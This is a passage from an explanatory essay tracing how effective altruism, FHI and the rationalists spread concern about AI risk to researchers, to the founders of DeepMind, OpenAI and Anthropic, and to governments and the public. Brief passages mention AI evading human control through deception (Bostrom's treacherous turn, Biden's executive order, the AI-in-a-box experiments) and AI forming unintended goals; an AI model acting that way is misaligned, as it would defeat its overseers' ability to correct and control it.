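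No influence got more than 10% of the points in the survey, which Eli Rose ran with a colleague, Claire Zabel. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* lists the influences that did well on several of the measures: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university effective altruism groups, FHI, and the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. A second group, OpenAI, CFAR and LessWrong, did as well on some measures and worse on others. Rose did not rank the items within either group.

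Effective altruism, FHI and the rationalists are each represented in the top group. Singer belongs there because he argued from the 1970s onwards that people in rich countries should do far more for distant strangers. He drew people to effective altruism, and some of them later took up AI.

The 10% ceiling depends partly on how the staff drew up their list. They classed 10 of the 34 items as rationalist. LessWrong before 2017, LessWrong since 2017 and Yudkowsky's writings were separate items, although someone could have read all three on the same website. FHI and Bostrom's works were also separate. Adding up the scores for each group might make one stand out more clearly, but Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scores on each measure because it feared readers would judge the others too harshly.

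Writing got less credit than its reputation among researchers might suggest. People attributed 60–70% of the listed items' influence to organisations and 20–30% to books, essays and blogs. On the one measure that also covered conversations with particular people, those people got about 30% of the credit and writing got about 15%. Someone who had read the Sequences might still need a friend or an adviser before changing career.

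The four measures also gave conflicting results, which should lower confidence in all of them. Local and university groups ranked first, or tied for first, when people answered open questions, but fourth or seventh when they were given the list. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second with the list and 13th or 15th without it. Its staff could see who had written each answer, and many respondents might one day want a grant, so Rose sensibly suggested ignoring that result. Politeness may also have raised the rankings of other organisations on the list.

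Rationalist items drew more dislike than the rest, and more people thought they had done harm. There were exceptions, and the least popular item, with only 17% of non-neutral opinions in its favour, was not a rationalist one. Reports of harm were rare enough that some rationalist items still had high net scores. But the survey probably understates the harm, because it mostly reached people who had stayed. Anyone whom LessWrong's manner had put off completely was unlikely to be invited.

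The survey's timing biases it in the other direction. Rose estimated that most of the influence it recorded dated from 2015 to 2018, and the staff had deliberately looked for people their advisers had noticed fairly recently. By 2015 Yudkowsky had finished the Sequences and was finishing the novel, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was already out. The survey mostly missed people who had joined because of LessWrong in 2010, and it best covered the years when 80,000 Hours was growing fast.

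The survey's most serious limitation is that a funder linked to effective altruism chose the respondents. Some of the funder's advisers worked for organisations on the list, and leaders of 80,000 Hours, MIRI, CFAR and FHI commented on the questionnaire. The funder's staff also looked for people who already knew effective altruist or related ideas, so a computer scientist who became worried through ordinary academic work would rarely have qualified. The survey therefore compares the groups with one another, and can't be used to estimate how many safety researchers were influenced by none of them.

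### First contact

Rose also read each person's account of how they had first come across these ideas. About 36% of the accounts involved a friend, relative or other personal contact, but no one person had introduced more than two respondents. The median respondent was 20 at the time, and the median year was 2015. Open Philanthropy found that school and university classes, mostly in philosophy, had introduced more people than Bostrom's work or Alexander's blog. Tim Urban's general-interest blog, Wait But Why, had introduced half as many as Giving What We Can.

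Thirteen of the 217 described finding two groups of ideas independently and learning later that they were connected. Often these were effective altruism and either the rationalists or Bostrom's work. Rose thought the true number was probably much higher, because nobody had been asked about this. These cases make it harder to say that one group recruited a particular person. Someone who read *Superintelligence* and separately found 80,000 Hours through a search engine could truthfully credit either.

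Few people first heard of effective altruism through FHI. When Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* asked respondents where they had first heard of it, only four of more than 2,000 wrote in FHI. The institute wasn't among the options, which kept the number down, and people may have known of Bostrom's work without connecting it to the movement. Still, FHI was in the top group a year later, and the contrast suggests that it mattered mostly to people who were already interested. It gave them somewhere to study and work, and Rose thought its presence helped explain why so many respondents had gone to Oxford as graduate students.

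### LessWrong's falling share

Effective altruists have been surveying their own movement since 2014, and these surveys give the longest record of where newcomers came from.

| Survey | First heard of effective altruism through LessWrong | Through 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 39.1% | 3–5% |
| 2018 | 12% | 8% |
| 2019 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 2024 | under 10% | 15.8% |

In 2014 LessWrong introduced more people to the movement than anything else. Its share of introductions fell by more than two-thirds within four years and has stayed low. Its influence on people after they were introduced has fallen less. About 44% of respondents called it important for getting them involved in 2014, and the figure has been around 20% since 2017. In 2024, 24% of men and 11% of women said LessWrong had been important to them. This gap limits how far a field could grow by relying on the site.

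In the 2018 survey, 26% of those who supported work on AI had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, compared with 12% of all respondents. People who came through LessWrong were therefore about 2.2 times as likely as the average respondent to support AI work (26 ÷ 12), and about 2.6 times as likely as people who came by other routes. This doesn't prove that the site persuaded them, since programmers may be more likely both to read LessWrong and to worry about AI. Nearly three-quarters of the AI supporters had first heard of effective altruism somewhere else.

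*EA Survey 2022*, by Willem Sleegers and David Moss, found that GiveWell, Giving What We Can and Alexander's blog had also become less common as introductions to effective altruism, while 80,000 Hours, local groups, podcasts and personal contacts had become more common. Moss pointed out that about as many respondents named GiveWell as in earlier surveys even though its percentage had fallen, so a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer people.

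Spending may explain part of the change. One reader of the 2022 results noted that Open Philanthropy had spent at least $211 million on expanding the longtermist side of effective altruism, and that 80,000 Hours had spent $2.6 million on marketing in 2022 alone. LessWrong had no comparable budget for finding readers. If this explanation is right, LessWrong's share fell at least as much because the movement succeeded in building other channels as because LessWrong lost appeal.

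The results also depend on who hears about each survey. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, an analysis of the 2020 survey, traced 23% of respondents to links from 80,000 Hours and only 4.4% to links from LessWrong or the Reddit forum for Alexander's blog. Respondents who came from these rationalist sites rated their involvement in effective altruism at 2.6 out of 5 on average, the lowest of any group. Rationalists who care about AI but not effective altruism have little reason to fill in the questionnaire, so the surveys probably miss many of them.

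The 2024 survey of effective altruists shows how much results can depend on how respondents reached the survey. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports roughly 1,850 respondents. The share who had first heard of the movement through Alexander's blog nearly doubled in two years, from 4.4% to 8.4%. It fell to 4.6% when the analysts left out people who had reached the survey through a link on the blog, so the increase is weak evidence of a rationalist revival. The same check lowered the share for 80,000 Hours from 15.8% to 11.5%, still well above its 2019 level.

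The rationalist share of people entering effective altruism has clearly fallen, mostly before 2018. The share of people entering AI safety has probably fallen too, since universities, training programmes and the news now reach people who have never seen LessWrong, but nobody seems to have measured this well. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers a 2024 survey of alignment researchers, but focuses on their demographics, personalities and opinions. No recent study appears to cover what brought them into the field as thoroughly as Open Philanthropy's did in 2020.

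### Concern without the theory

Surveys of recruits leave out the much larger number of AI experts who never joined these communities. In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a central step in the argument for AI risk. Committed readers of Bostrom or LessWrong would probably recognise the term.

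The experts who were least worried also knew the fewest of these concepts. Field concluded that advocates should begin by explaining the basic ideas. That might work, but the experts' lack of concern could also explain their ignorance, since people who aren't worried have less reason to read about safety. It follows more clearly from the two percentages that over half of the sample had become concerned without ever having heard of the term, even if every expert who knew it was concerned.

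## How the concern reached the founders of AI companies

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most intellectual work. Before they started these companies, several of the founders had encountered the argument that such a system could be catastrophic.

The evidence for how the concern reached the founders is uneven. Some contacts are documented in emails or in records of prizes or grants from the time. Others are only reported, usually by a participant who had reasons to tell the story in a certain way. The rest are inferred from who knew whom.

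### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, links the company to the early mailing lists and to the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). His contact with the institute is documented, since he won a $10,000 prize from its Canadian branch. He finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008.

In 2011 Legg told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Asked how likely human extinction was soon after that, he answered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said nobody had a good estimate. But he disagreed with the institute about what to do. The institute wanted to work out how to make AI safe before anyone built it. Legg thought such work would be shaky until people knew what kind of machine they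 were dealing with, which was a reason to start building one.

The claim that the institute gave Legg his ambition is only an inference. He has said that after reading a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil around 2001, he came to expect human-level AI within a few decades. The institute influenced Hassabis even less. He was "never part of the Singularity crowd", according to Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, which a LessWrong *Book review* quotes at length.

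The two founders needed money from that crowd. The institute had run the Singularity Summit, a public conference on AI and the future, since 2006. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was one of its backers. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the summit in San Francisco in August 2010, and Hassabis has said that they went hoping to meet Thiel. They talked to him at a party at his house. Hassabis knew that Thiel played chess, so he skipped the sales pitch and said the game is interesting because the bishop and the knight are worth about the same but move so differently. Thiel invited them back the next day and later invested.

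The account of the conversation comes from Hassabis. The accounts of Yudkowsky's part in it come from journalists and from Altman, who wasn't involved. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky only with "a role in introducing" the founders to their first funder, which seems appropriately cautious.

It is harder to say how much the introduction mattered. Mallaby writes that Thiel liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else believed in it, and that by late 2012 he wouldn't invest more because the field had become too expensive and too mainstream. So an introduction mattered a lot in 2010, but by late 2012 the founders might have managed without one.

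Yudkowsky's essays had drawn in Jaan Tallinn, who also became an early investor. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn said the institute's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem, since the AI developers he spoke to weren't necessarily aware of it. He also quoted Moshe Looks, a Google researcher, who had told developers at FHI's conference that January to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying".

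Of the three groups, Yudkowsky's has the strongest evidence of having influenced DeepMind's founders. That evidence is stronger for his institute and its summit than for LessWrong, which was only 18 months old when the summit took place. When DeepMind was founded, FHI had not yet held its conference and effective altruism did not yet have a name.

### OpenAI: Musk and Google

DeepMind then helped to alarm Elon Musk about AI. By several accounts, Musk told Hassabis in 2012 that a settlement on Mars would give people somewhere to go if things went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis answered that an AI could follow them there. Musk invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it in early 2014, but Hassabis chose Google, which could promise enough computing power.

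Musk testified in April 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission, that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, explains the insult as a word for someone who favours humans over future digital life. Musk took it as proof that Page wasn't worried enough about AI. Party guests reportedly overheard an argument of this kind, so it probably took place, though Musk dated it to 2015 and his biographer Walter Isaacson puts it in 2013. The claim that OpenAI was founded because of it rests on Musk's word.

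Musk also had an interest in telling the story that way. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that he had lost a struggle for control and was suing out of "sour grapes". He acknowledged in court that his own AI company, xAI, is run for profit (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). The jury found in May that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Fortune, 2026) or settle the question of motives.

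The emails in the court record are better evidence than the testimony, because the founders wrote them at the time. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In June he proposed making safety "a first-class requirement" and putting five people in charge: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. Moskovitz was already effective altruism's largest donor, but Altman may have thought of him just as a rich technologist. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), evidence submitted before the trial supports the claim that Musk and Altman agreed to build AI more responsibly than Google and Facebook.

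Much of the founders' fear was about who would control AI. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, later reminded him of his worry that Hassabis might create "an AGI dictatorship". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes both. A dictatorship would require an AI that obeys its owner, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky had mainly warned that people might be unable to control AI at all. The remedies also differ, because a rival company may prevent a monopoly but doesn't make an AI's goals easier to specify.

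### OpenAI: Altman, Bostrom and Yudkowsky

Three months before that first email, Altman had described the more familiar danger in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, the blog post in which he recommended *Superintelligence*. He put the fourth premise, instrumental convergence, in ordinary language. He wrote that we wash our hands because bacteria are in the way, not because we wish them ill, and that a machine might get rid of us for the same reason.

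In the second part of the post, which called for government regulation, Altman doubted that rules could keep a superhuman machine confined and referred readers to Yudkowsky's "AI-in-a-box" experiments. He thanked seven people for reading drafts, including Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, and "especially" Dario Amodei, who later founded Anthropic. The post is therefore evidence that by February 2015 Altman had read Bostrom, knew of Yudkowsky's work and was in touch with people from both MIRI and effective altruism.

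Eight years later, Altman credited Yudkowsky with a larger role, tweeting on 3 February 2023 that he had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the full tweet, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces, Altman said that Yudkowsky got "many of us" interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when the idea was far outside respectable opinion, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". He also said Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel peace prize for it.

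Altman is a good witness to the first and third claims, since he was there. The first is easy to believe. He told Bloomberg, in remarks that Fortune (2025) reported, that AGI was so far from the mainstream in 2014 that people were afraid to talk to him, and anyone curious about AGI then had few other writers to read. The third is vaguer, because Altman didn't explain what Yudkowsky had done. He was also teasing Yudkowsky, who had become one of his fiercest critics and would have hated to hear that he had sped up the development of AGI.

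Rationalist criticism reached the founders once OpenAI existed. Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, attacked the new company's plan to share its work. It opens with a fable about handing out instructions for nuclear weapons to every household. About two weeks later someone sent the post to Musk, who forwarded it to his colleagues. Sutskever replied with a fair summary of its argument, which was that if AI could improve very suddenly, and a safe one was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help any unscrupulous person with enough computers. He concluded that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to AGI, and that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the results. Musk answered "Yup". The post led the founders to state privately that their openness was temporary, though it did not stop anyone from pursuing AGI.

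OpenAI's funding was far larger than that of the early groups. In August 2015 Karnofsky put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each. That November Musk told his OpenAI co-founders to announce a $1 billion commitment so that they wouldn't sound hopeless next to Google, though his own donations came to at least $38 million. Effective altruism's money came in 2017, when Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

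Bostrom's influence on OpenAI's two chairmen is the best documented, because both publicly recommended his book before founding the organization. Altman's tweet is a strong reason to rank Yudkowsky close behind. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky seems to have suggested starting a company, and judging by the emails, Google did more than either of them to persuade the founders that they had to start one.

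### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and started Anthropic in 2021. By their own account, they wanted to take safety more seriously, but the split also involved trust in OpenAI's leaders.

Their ties to effective altruism are older and better documented. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that he advised it on AI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. The couple later married, and Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. Amanda Askell, a philosopher on Anthropic's early staff who shapes the character of its AI model Claude, also signed the pledge early. Dylan Matthews met her at EA Global in 2015.

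Anthropic's early investors came from the same circles. Tallinn led the first funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX put in about $500 million the following year. Muehlhauser, by then at Open Philanthropy, sat on the board for a time. In 2023 Anthropic named the first trustees of a body that would later elect most of its directors. One of them was Jason Matheny, who in 2007 had been looking for something more rigorous than Yudkowsky's essays to send to his friends.

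Anthropic's leaders have been reluctant to associate the company with effective altruism. In March 2025 Daniela Amodei told *Wired* that she didn't identify with the movement's terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Commentators on the Effective Altruism Forum found this less than candid, given that her husband and the company's funders had ties to the movement. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei criticised people who think about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He also mentioned that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, a kind of pledge that is common among effective altruists.

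Both of them may have been describing their present views accurately, since people do drop labels, but they also had good reasons to distance themselves from effective altruism after FTX collapsed. The company's history doesn't depend on what its founders now call themselves. Effective altruism can claim more credit for Anthropic than any of the three groups can for DeepMind or OpenAI. The movement supplied friendships, investors and trustees. The claim that the founders would have done something else with their careers without it remains an inference.

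### Did the warnings start the race?

If these groups deserve credit for making founders take AI risk seriously, they may also deserve blame for what the founders did next. The argument needs four premises:

1. Warnings about AGI helped to persuade people to found or fund companies that would build it.
2. Those companies made AGI arrive sooner than it otherwise would have.
3. An earlier arrival is more dangerous, because it leaves less time to learn how to control such systems.
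4. Whatever good the founders' concern did inside the companies doesn't make up for the lost time.

The first premise is well supported, at least for OpenAI. Saying that a technology could decide the future of humanity implies that it will be extraordinarily powerful, and an ambitious listener may conclude that he should be the one to control it. Legg had already warned in the 2011 interview that greater awareness could be a "double edged sword", because companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

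People inside the movement disagree widely about how much it sped up the arrival of AGI. In a 2023 argument among rationalists, one said he was very angry about what had happened and estimated that their community had brought AGI forward by about five years. In a separate comment, someone put the chance of a speed-up of more than a decade at only about 3%. Another commenter had assumed that people meant 10 to 40 years, and wouldn't have traded the whole history of LessWrong, including its account of the alignment problem, for five extra years. The lowest estimate was under four years. These are guesses by people with strong feelings about the answer, and none rests on a model that an outsider could check.

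There is an argument for that lowest estimate. If serious work on AGI had started ten years later without the warnings, video games would still have created a market for the chips AI needs, so the late starters would have had much faster hardware. They could have repeated a decade of progress in a few years. On this view, starting a decade earlier brings AGI forward by much less than a decade. A later start might even have been more dangerous, because progress would have been more abrupt and fewer people would have been studying safety at the time.

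There is good evidence that others would have built powerful AI anyway. Researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio were developing neural networks long before LessWrong existed. Facebook offered more for DeepMind in 2014 than Google did, so two of the world's richest companies already wanted to buy it. As a student, about twenty years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Musk reportedly listed AI among the five things most likely to affect humanity's future. Without the book, he might still have started an AI company, perhaps one with less interest in safety.

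But it is much less certain that these particular companies would have existed. In an interview reported by Barchart, Altman said the decision to start OpenAI was "coin flippy" through 2015, because AGI sounded crazy and DeepMind seemed impossibly far ahead. A small push could have settled such a close decision, and people worried about AI were giving the founders several.

The companies also gave one another reasons to rush, and each new one began partly because its founders didn't trust the last one with AGI. Hassabis had hoped that the best researchers would build AGI together in one careful project, without competitors to hurry them. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, and in Mallaby's account they used what they heard there to help set up a rival, OpenAI. Hassabis felt double-crossed. Five years later, some of OpenAI's staff left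 to found Anthropic. Mallaby also writes that OpenAI released ChatGPT in a hurry in 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar.

Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. The *Book review* questions this because, by Mallaby's own account, Musk and Altman started it for reasons unrelated to China, the usual excuse for hurrying.

Defenders of the founders concentrate on the fourth premise. They argue that if somebody was going to build AGI, it is better for the leading companies to employ people who worry about it. Much of the best-equipped safety research does take place inside those companies. But safety work can also speed up AI development. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, published a method for training AI on human preferences. People compare two examples of a system's behaviour, a second program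 learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the system trains to score well with that program. The lead author, Paul Christiano, wanted a way to convey goals that nobody can write down, which is the problem the fifth premise describes. The method later helped turn language models into chatbots that people wanted to use, and this contributed to ChatGPT's success.

Christiano has argued that holding the method back would only have hidden what the models could do, and that progress would then have come more suddenly. This is the same argument as the one about late starters and fast chips, and it has the same weakness. A delay of a few years is worth having if people use it to prepare, and nobody knows whether they would have.

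It is therefore easier to assign blame for the race than for the technology. Large companies were already pursuing powerful AI, but fear of what one of them might do with it helped to produce two more competitors. Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not recommend that response. *Superintelligence* discussed at length how a race could lead developers to neglect safety, and Altman and Musk had both praised Bostrom's book before they joined the race.

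## How the concern reached governments and the public

Altman's 2015 blog post came up in the US Senate on 16 May 2023, when he testified about regulating AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out its line that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, and Altman answered the question about jobs.

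By then some officials had known the actual argument for years. Most had learned of it through people who had worked at FHI or were paid by effective altruist donors. The wider public heard it later, mainly from other people.

### *The Precipice* and the United Nations

Bostrom's UN briefing in 2015 doesn't seem to have led to any decision about AI. Toby Ord got further with *The Precipice*, a book for general readers published in March 2020. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at one in six. AI with the wrong goals accounted for most of that, at one in ten. He gave engineered pandemics one in 30, and nuclear war and climate change about one in 1,000 each. Ord presented these figures as his own rough judgements. He also looked for comparisons that officials would remember, such as that the body overseeing the ban on biological weapons had a smaller budget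 than an average McDonald's restaurant.

Martin Rees published a book on existential risk for a wide audience in 2003, though Sandberg calls Ord's *The Precipice* the first. The UN Secretary-General's staff consulted Ord about existential risk and what it means for future generations, and he contributed to the UN's 2020 *Human Development Report*. In a speech to the General Assembly in September 2021, Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, compared humanity to a sixteen-year-old and quoted Ord's remark that we are "just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble".

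Johnson was talking about climate change, a few weeks before Britain hosted a climate summit. He used Ord's words to describe a danger that Ord considered a hundred times less likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe. So the speech is evidence that someone in Downing Street was reading Ord, but not that Johnson worried about AI. Two years earlier, he had wondered before the same assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators".

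FHI employed Ord while he wrote the book, and FHI's funding came increasingly from effective altruism. Open Philanthropy gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was the largest donation Oxford's philosophy faculty had ever received, though FHI never managed to spend much of it.

### Britain and the Bletchley summit

In 2021 Ord and ten co-authors published *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks. A minister praised it in a speech. Several junior FHI researchers also went on secondment to government departments to advise on technology.

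The rationalists' best-known reader in government was Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser until November 2020. His blog linked to MIRI, Overcoming Bias and Yudkowsky's website. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher* (2026), which retells a *Wall Street Journal* profile, says London's rationalist community gained influence in government through him. The links are evidence of what he read, but it is harder to name an AI policy that resulted, and he had been out of office for almost three years when Britain hosted its AI summit. He has since become less friendly to the rationalist label, giving *AI and power* (Cummings, 2026) the subtitle "Greek myths are truer than 'rationalism'".

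Britain's main effort on AI safety began in April 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government promised £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. Sunak chose Ian Hogarth to run it. Hogarth was a technology investor who had just written in the *Financial Times* that companies must slow the race to "God-like AI". In May Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, and the official statement afterwards mentioned existential threats. In a speech that October, Sunak said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely.

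A week later he hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked as codebreakers. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration agreeing that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

British taxpayers funded the taskforce and the summit, so the three groups contributed people rather than money. Paul Christiano sat on the taskforce's advisory board, and David Krueger helped to plan its research. Jade Leung, who had belonged to FHI's governance team when it started in 2017 and co-wrote *Future Proof*, became chief technology officer of the AI Safety Institute, the permanent body that grew out of the taskforce. The government needed staff who had already thought about how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and in 2023 few people had.

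None of them seems to have persuaded Sunak to act in the first place. ChatGPT had made AI an issue for every government, and the heads of three leading AI companies had told him in person that it might be dangerous. FHI and the movement had more influence on what Britain did next, because they had trained some of the people who could carry it out.

### Washington's advisers and Biden's executive order

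In the United States, the movement's money played a larger part. Jason Matheny ran the intelligence agencies' research arm from 2015 to 2018. In 2019 he founded a think tank on technology and security at Georgetown University, with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. He then worked in the White House under Joe Biden, and in 2022 he became head of RAND, a research organisation that has advised the American government since the 1940s. Officials who would have ignored a philosopher or a blogger could take the subject seriously when someone with his career raised it.

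Brendan Bordelon described the wider network in two articles for *Politico* in late 2023. The first, in October, was mostly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows with technical knowledge in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy was its main funder. Critics told Bordelon that such fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to distant catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also suspected that strict licensing would benefit the biggest AI companies, some of which had ties to the same donors. Horizon replied that it didn't tell its fellows what to think.

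In December Bordelon reported that RAND had helped to draft Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October, and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. Much of the order dealt with issues such as fraud, privacy and jobs, but it also required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Its list of dangerous abilities included evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", which closely resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn.

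The wording suggests that somebody involved knew the AI safety literature, but it doesn't show why Biden signed the order. Bruce Reed, the White House official who oversaw it, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, and had found more to worry about. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so the reporting rule lasted less than fifteen months.

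### The Future of Life Institute in Brussels

The European Commission's first draft of its AI Act, from April 2021, regulated AI according to its use. It classed a program for sorting job applications as high-risk, but barely addressed models that could sort applications, write essays and do many other tasks. FLI lobbied for the law to cover these general-purpose models, arguing that otherwise the legal duties would fall on small firms that built products on a model and not on the company that made it.

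EU governments added general-purpose AI to their version of the AI Act during 2022 and adopted that version in December, a week after ChatGPT appeared. They had therefore taken up the subject before ChatGPT, though its release probably made the final rules tougher. The Act passed in 2024 puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Its preamble mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that few legislators would have written without outside influence.

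FLI was not the only organisation asking for this, and lobbyists tend to overstate their influence. But it had started early and could afford to keep going. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens worth about $665 million, so it didn't need money from Musk or Open Philanthropy. FLI doesn't clearly belong to any of the three groups, although its founders Tallinn and Tegmark had ties to Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

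FHI did less in Brussels. Allan Dafoe spoke to the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. Sandberg includes a photograph of Bostrom talking with Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members who steered the AI Act through Parliament, but the photograph dates from 2024, after negotiators had settled the main terms.

### Two letters and an article in *Time*

FLI also introduced many people to the argument. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, it published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Musk, Russell, Yoshua Bengio and eventually more than 30,000 others signed it. No laboratory paused, but in April Tudorache and eleven other members of the European Parliament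 responded by calling for a world summit on AI. American politicians were slower to take up the issue. Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world's biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was still complaining that Congress had done nothing since the letter.

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. On 29 March he published an article in *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. If somebody built superhuman AI under present conditions, he wrote, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". A reporter read that phrase at the White House the next day, and people in the briefing room laughed.

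On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about much else could sign it. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. Sunak quoted it in his October speech.

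Krueger had suggested the one-sentence format. Open Philanthropy had given the centre about $5 million the year before, so it is fair to say that effective altruism helped pay for the statement. But journalists reported it because of who had signed, and Hinton and Bengio owed their reputations to neural networks. Although the movement's money could not have bought the signatures, it made them easier to collect.

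### What people told pollsters

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, 61% of Americans agreed that AI threatens humanity's future, and 22% disagreed. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans that spring which of five dangers was most likely to cause human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. The two results are compatible because people readily agree with alarming statements that pollsters present to them. Neither poll tested whether people knew why anyone expects AI to be dangerous, so the results are better evidence of worry than of familiarity with the argument.

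Far fewer people know of effective altruism, the movement behind much of the work. In 2022 Rethink Priorities asked over 6,000 American adults whether they had heard of it, then checked by asking them to explain it. On a generous reading of their answers, 6.7% had heard of it, or 2.6% on a strict one. The collapse of FTX that November put effective altruism in the news, so the figure has probably risen. Nobody seems to have run a similar poll on FHI or LessWrong, which are even more obscure. If the three groups shaped public opinion, they did so almost entirely through other people and under other names.

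### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

At the start of 2024 MIRI announced that it would put public communication ahead of research. The main result so far is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. It is the clearest case of the rationalists bringing the argument to a mass audience.

The book relies heavily on the claim that engineers grow modern AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and nobody chooses the goals that form along the way. The book compares this with evolution, which "trained" people to seek energy-rich food, but people then invented sweeteners with no energy in them. An AI might likewise end up wanting something that merely accompanied high scores during training. Yudkowsky has said he meant the paperclip maximiser to illustrate the same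 failure. The book recommends a treaty that would bar anyone from owning more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

The book reached the top ten of the *New York Times* non-fiction list. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and the actor Stephen Fry both recommended it. Reviewers disagreed sharply, and even sympathetic ones often thought the book didn't justify the certainty of its title. William MacAskill, who takes AI risk very seriously, thought it relied too heavily on evolution and on the assumption that AI's abilities would jump suddenly.

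Even a bestselling book reaches only a small part of the population, so campaigners have tried other ways to reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for online creators, including former climate activists and someone who had recently switched from making videos about books. Fellows had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, from lost jobs to catastrophe. In March 2026, Soares and Krueger both spoke at a protest in San Francisco that Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* called the largest on AI safety in American history.

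### Bernie Sanders and the bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders, a Vermont independent who twice sought the Democratic presidential nomination, has taken the argument further than any other American politician. On 4 March 2026 he posted a video in which he asked AI experts in Silicon Valley, including Yudkowsky, whether humanity was in danger. *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges 2026), which attacks the whole field, reproduces the post as proof of Yudkowsky's influence.

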